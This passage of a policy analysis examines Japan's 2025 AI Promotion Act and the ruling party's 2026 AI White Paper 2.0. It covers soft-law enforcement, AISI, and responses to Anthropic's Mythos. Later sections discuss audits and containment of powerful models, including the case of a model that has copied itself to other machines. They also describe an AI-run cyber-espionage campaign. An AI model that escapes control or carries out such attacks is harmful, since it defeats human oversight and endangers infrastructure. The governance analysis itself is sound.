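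The law that followed dealt mainly with the first problem. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of them on research, computing facilities, education and a new AI headquarters led by the prime minister. The Act has no special category for frontier models. Its basic principles list crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of improper AI use, but not disinformation or loss of control.

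Three articles matter most for regulating developers. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. This is broad enough to include a frontier developer, but the Act does not define cooperation or penalize refusal. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a legal newsletter, describes Article 7 as in effect the only provision addressed to companies.

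Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and considers a response. It can then give companies guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". The article does not empower it to inspect premises, order a correction or fine anyone. The stronger second step that Ishiba had described therefore seems to be missing, unless "other necessary measures" covers it.

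Article 13 is the Act's link to Hiroshima, since it requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, though it names none. In its outline of the Act, the government promises a legal system that follows "international guidelines" and can serve as a model for the world. The Hiroshima texts were already part of Japanese guidance. In April 2024 the ministries had published the AI Guidelines for Business, which CSIS describes as consistent with the Hiroshima Code. Article 13 gave this kind of guidance a basis in statute.

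The government adopted its Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that they set out principles for everyone involved in AI and measures for particular groups, but let each organisation decide what is appropriate for it. The route from Hiroshima to domestic policy is thus fairly direct, but the legal duty falls only on the government, which must publish the guidance that developers may decide how to apply.

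In a resolution attached to the bill, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), the Cabinet Committee of the Diet's lower house asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, an issue the Act had left out. Alignment means making AI act in accordance with human values and purposes. This is relevant to loss of control, but the request imposes no duty on companies. The committee also asked for stronger action against deepfake pornography, especially involving children.

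### What is known of Shiozaki's support

The McCain Institute credits Shiozaki with a "central role" in both the Act and the Hiroshima AI Process but gives no details for either. He may have worked on the bill within the party or helped to win support for it in the Diet. No article of the Act can be traced to him, and there is no documented speech from 2024 or 2025 in which he explains why he backed a law without penalties.

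His other remarks suggest a plausible reason. In his June 2023 address he favoured partnership with foreign developers. In January 2026, according to Kwaak, he described a future in which Japanese models for specific uses would complement American general-purpose models, within a framework of regulation. A law that encouraged investment without driving foreign developers away would suit this strategy. But neither remark shows whether he thought the rules for frontier models should be binding.

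### Whether the Act can restrain a frontier developer

Suppose a foreign developer finds that its new model can plan cyberattacks, and declines to show Japanese officials the test results. Under the 2024 draft, officials could have demanded a report, inspected the company and punished it for refusing, at least if the law could be applied effectively to foreign developers. Under the Act, they can investigate and offer advice. *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI*, an International Bar Association article, concludes that the Act creates no enforceable rights or duties.

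Defenders reply that the Act was always meant to work alongside other laws. Criminal law still applies to a fraudster who uses AI, and medical law to an AI-based device. In the CSIS interview, Habuka argues that AI often amplifies existing risks instead of creating new ones, so regulators can usually adapt the laws they have. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, also defends combining soft and hard law as effective in Japan's legal and cultural setting. Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance even without penalties.

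This is a good answer for a Japanese bank or hospital that uses AI, but it is much less convincing for frontier models, because most of their developers are foreign and may not have the same relationship with Japanese officials. Existing laws also tend to apply to a particular use or after harm has occurred, whereas the 2024 drafters wanted information about dangerous models beforehand. The CSIS paper on Japan's governance strategy is broadly sympathetic to soft law but concedes that malicious actors will not follow guidelines.

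The Act includes a review clause, and by November 2026 officials were preparing amendments that would add penalties, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

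## Agentic AI, cyberattacks and containment in the 2026 white paper

Shiozaki's only documented remarks on AI policy since late 2025 concern industrial strategy. Kwaak reported that in January 2026, when discussing specialised Japanese models, Shiozaki also said Japan did not want to compete head-to-head with American models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. He mentioned regulation but, in the remarks on record, named no particular danger. He has no documented statement on AI agents, superintelligence, AISI or Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed Japan's government in spring 2026.

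*AI White Paper 2.0*, released by Shiozaki's Liberal Democratic Party in May 2026, covers most of these subjects. It is mainly about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan their own steps towards a goal, use outside tools and check the results without being instructed at each step. Most of its 50 pages are about spreading such systems through industry and government. The fifth and last chapter deals with risk and regulation.

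The white paper's industrial strategy is similar to what Shiozaki said in January. The paper argued that a home-grown general-purpose model would not be enough to make Japan competitive. It favoured "AI sovereignty", which combines foreign technology with Japanese strengths in robotics, chip-making equipment and specialised models. But Shiozaki and the party had held similar views since 2023, so the similarity does not show that he wrote any of the paper.

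The title page credits the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee as a body. Masaaki Taira became its chair under Prime Minister Takaichi, according to bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*, and a 2026 conference programme, *AI & Blockchain*, also lists him as chair. An annex lists a working group of seven outside experts, three of whom had helped write the 2024 draft law. Neither the title page nor the annex names Shiozaki. His last documented party post in this field dates from March 2025, when Coinlive named him as leader of a web3 working group in the same party headquarters. He may have taken part in the subcommittee's work, but his role in forming the party positions in the fifth chapter is undocumented.

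### Regulation, technical control and literacy

The 2026 white paper aims to end the argument over whether Japan needs more or less regulation. It argues that people will trust AI only if rules, technical control and user literacy work together.

The 2026 white paper predicts that more people will let AI agents shop and sign contracts for them. If an agent buys the wrong thing, a law can settle who pays but cannot stop the purchase. A guardrail, which is a limit built into the system, might block large payments, and a record of the agent's actions would help an investigator find the fault. Neither would help much if the user approved a payment to a fraudulent seller. The white paper therefore also calls for AI education from primary school onwards and more public advice desks for people harmed by AI.

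The 2026 white paper predicts that damage from malfunctioning agents will extend to people's lives and property, and even national security. It also identifies a weakness in Japan's strategy. Companies that build specialised products on general-purpose models depend on the safety of those models, which often come from abroad. Shiozaki's strategy has the same weakness, though he is not on record discussing it.

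Japanese lawmakers normally wait for "legislative facts", meaning evidence that a problem exists and needs a statute, before they legislate. In the chapter's boldest argument, the Liberal Democratic Party said that this meant waiting for a serious accident, and that AI was changing society too quickly for such an approach. It wanted the Diet to keep reviewing and updating binding law, alongside guidelines. In 2023 the party had treated the speed of the technology as a reason to rely mostly on soft law, but by 2026 it saw that speed as a reason to amend statutes faster.

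The case for acting early is strongest where one accident could be catastrophic, because nobody can learn by trial and error. It is weaker for ordinary harms, since a law written in advance may target the wrong problem. The 2026 white paper does not distinguish between these cases. It also praises the 2025 Act's soft-law approach as a reference for other countries, a few pages after warning that Japan had few effective ways to deal with problems outside existing law.

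Disinformation is almost absent from this chapter, though it was the most prominent danger in the short versions of the 2023 white paper. The 2026 white paper mentions harm from deepfakes once here, together with copyright infringement, and then discusses agents and cyberattacks.

### Espionage and software flaws

The chapter gives two examples of the new cyber threat. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had detected and blocked what it called the first large-scale cyber-espionage operation in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. In April 2026 the company withheld Mythos, then its latest model, from general release because it could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software on its own. The white paper accepts that such abilities also help defenders, but warns that attackers could get them first and strike at a speed and scale that existing defences could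 not handle.

The espionage campaign was a real attack, whereas Mythos showed an ability that attackers might obtain. Both examples concern misuse, even though the AI worked largely on its own. In the espionage case, the AI did what its users wanted, so they had not lost control of it.

Both examples also rest on Anthropic's own announcements. The company had a commercial interest in Japan, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken to party members in October 2025 about responsible AI and Anthropic's plans for the Japanese market. This does not justify dismissing the warnings, but it shows how much Japanese policymakers depended on what a foreign developer chose to tell them.

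Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, only 16 days before the subcommittee met to finalise the white paper. None of the 26 agenda items in the annex mentions the model.

Meanwhile, on 12 May, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to take cybersecurity measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). Two days later Taira, who also led the party's cybersecurity headquarters, handed her a separate proposal on the threat. Takaichi called the search for vulnerabilities a "race against time", according to Jiji Press's *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026).

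On 18 May, nine government bodies issued a joint alert, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), to operators of critical infrastructure. They asked the operators' senior managers to prepare for faster and larger attacks and to consider using advanced AI in their own defence. In Jiji Press's *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Taira said he also wanted American technology companies involved in the response. Taira therefore spoke publicly for the party on Mythos, and Shiozaki has no documented part in the response.

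In the white paper, the party asked the National Cybersecurity Office to start checking the systems of government agencies and infrastructure operators at once rather than wait for a new cyber-defence law to take effect. It also called for operators to test their plans for keeping services running during an AI-driven attack, and for banks to hold joint exercises and share early warnings.

The office should also study the system cards that developers publish, which describe a model's abilities and the results of safety tests. This would be useful and take few resources, but officials would learn only what the developer had decided to make public.

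### Penalties, reporting and a stronger AISI

The Liberal Democratic Party asked the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, including penalties, against "bad-faith operators" that do not comply with requests under Article 16 of the 2025 Act. As with the 2024 draft law, the aim was for Japan to know at least as much as other major powers in an emergency.

Such a penalty would mainly punish developers for not answering questions. A developer could answer every question, release a dangerous model anyway and avoid the penalty. The white paper also does not define bad faith, so it is unclear how officials would treat a foreign company that withheld test results to protect trade secrets.

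The second legal proposal was more tentative. The party asked the government to keep examining whether companies whose AI is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. The drafters traced this idea to the 2024 draft, which would have selected developers partly by the scale of their models. Importance to society is a better test than scale for an AI system that runs a power grid. However, it could miss a model that can break into a Japanese utility even though none of them uses it, which was the kind of danger Mythos had raised.

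The 2026 white paper also calls for a stronger AISI to evaluate models and help officials in a crisis. According to a Cabinet Office (内閣府) briefing, the government founded the institute in February 2024, and its main achievements include guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming. It also leads joint testing within an international network of similar bodies.

The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, spoke to party members in November 2025. In December the subcommittee issued an urgent proposal on strengthening AISI, and the white paper renewed the request. The party wanted the government to:

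- use Britain's institute as the benchmark for the number and quality of staff
- send more officials from the ministries to work there
- offer high and flexible salaries to technical experts from Japan and abroad
- put the institute's funding on a secure footing

These steps would help, because officials cannot judge a developer's safety tests without people who understand them. But the 2026 white paper does not call for a legal right to examine a model before its release, so a larger AISI would still need the developer's permission.

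The party also wanted Japan to host an international AI summit in fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029) to promote Japan's approach to governing AI.

### Audits and containment

In the white paper, the party asked the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications to continue the Hiroshima AI Process with the G7 and strengthen ties with partners outside it. In the paper's most far-reaching sentence on frontier AI, the party added that as AI advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ministry should lead talks between countries on when to audit especially powerful models that could threaten society and how to contain them if a threat arises.

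This would take the process well beyond its voluntary code and questionnaire. An international audit would need agreed standards, and auditors whom other governments trust. Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters wrote that countries must jointly build systems for risk assessment and technical auditing to make the Hiroshima AI Process more effective.

The timing of an audit matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released to the public. An audit just before release comes too late if a thief has already copied the model, or if the developer has been using it internally for months. Such an audit might never happen for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release.

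An audit during training could find a dangerous ability sooner, but the model would still be changing, and the developer would have to admit outsiders at a commercially sensitive stage. Auditors who wait until after release can study real incidents, but by then the developer may have published the model's weights, and nobody can recall every copy. A serious regime would probably need audits at more than one stage. The party left the timing of audits to the proposed talks.

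It did not define containment either. The term might mean that a developer runs a model only on isolated computers, cuts off its users or shuts it down. It might also mean that governments help one another trace stolen copies and disconnect the machines running them. The party wanted countries to discuss what to do once a threat had arisen, which suggests emergency measures more than precautions. Putting emergency measures first would be a poor approach to the most serious cases, because a model that has already copied itself to other machines is much harder to contain than one that never had a network connection.

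In international talks, Japan would also be discussing measures that it could not impose at home. The 2026 white paper does not propose giving Japanese officials the power to shut down a model. It assigns cyber emergencies to the National Cybersecurity Office and the international talks to the communications ministry, but it does not assign anyone to deal with a dangerous model in a Japanese data centre.

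The proposal's reference to AGI and its use of the word "containment" suggest a concern about loss of control, though the party never quite states one. Containment would be an odd remedy for biased answers or copyright infringement. In March 2026 the subcommittee had also heard from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at a session on the arrival of the AGI era.

However, the dangers the chapter describes are malfunctions and human attackers, not a system that resists correction or pursues aims of its own. Containment could equally mean stopping criminals from using a stolen model. The drafters quoted Legg on the scale of the coming change to society, not on any danger from it.

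The 2026 white paper usually treats control of AI as a question about other countries. One passage on AI sovereignty discusses the goals that AI systems maximise and the values they put first, which is close to the problem of alignment. It proposes making these goals comparable across several models, so that users can see the differences and choose. That protects Japan from depending on one company's values, but does little about a model that departs from the goals its developer intended.

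The 2026 white paper hardly describes the danger that humans might be unable to control AGI. Its proposal is still an advance on the 2024 white paper, which warned of that danger but offered no specific measure against it.

Taira's June speech, as summarised by the Boston Global Forum, was more explicit about loss of control than the white paper. Taira also implied that China should join the talks on audits and containment, a question the white paper leaves open.

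### What the government adopted

The government's AI Strategy Headquarters approved a new national plan on 10 July 2026 without changing the draft, according to the minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第５回）議事概要* (2026). The governance section of *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) takes up only some of the party's proposals.

| White paper proposal | July 2026 plan |
|---|---|
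| Consider penalties under Article 16 | More agile use of Article 16 and continuous review of the Act, but no mention of penalties |
| Consider safety reports from operators of critical AI | No such duty |
| Strengthen AISI | More technical staff and better facilities for evaluation |
| Check important systems for vulnerabilities | Checks using frontier AI, as part of a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield |
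| Host a summit in fiscal 2028 | A summit in Japan "at an early date" |
| Extend the Hiroshima AI Process | Further development and expansion of the process |
| Lead talks on audits and containment | A leading role in talks on governing frontier AI, with no mention of audit timing or containment |

The government mostly accepted the proposals that needed staff, money or diplomacy. It left out the two that might have placed new legal burdens on companies, although its promise to review the Act kept both possible. By November officials were preparing amendments with penalties, which brought policy closer to the white paper. There is no sign that the government has taken up the proposal on containment.

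In some respects the plan goes further than the party's chapter on risk. It calls for AISI to evaluate frontier models proactively to deter threats to national security. It also covers terrorism with chemical, biological and nuclear materials, which the chapter does not mention, and supports technology for identifying AI-made content.

The match between the two documents does not prove that the party persuaded the government. A Cabinet Office paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), shows that an official working group had already discussed a stronger AISI three times in February and March 2026. The party's urgent proposal came even earlier, so it may have influenced those discussions. The two sides also shared advisers. The minutes of a government panel in April, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026), list Naoto Ikegai and Atsushi Okada, who also belonged to the party's working group.

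The white paper has attracted little published criticism. Press coverage mainly covered its general direction. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) stressed the attempt to combine oversight with growth, while News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* focused on technological independence.

Sakamoto, a data scientist at the Daiwa Institute of Research who advises companies on Mythos, took a more critical view of Japan's readiness. In July, Sakamoto wrote in *AI 時代に自社のサイバー対策は正解なのか？* (坂本, 2026) that questions from clients had died down, but that none of their practical problems had been solved. Three months was a short time to repair old computer systems, but the party had called stronger cyber-defence a precondition for its whole plan to spread AI through the economy, and by Sakamoto's account many companies did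 not yet have it.
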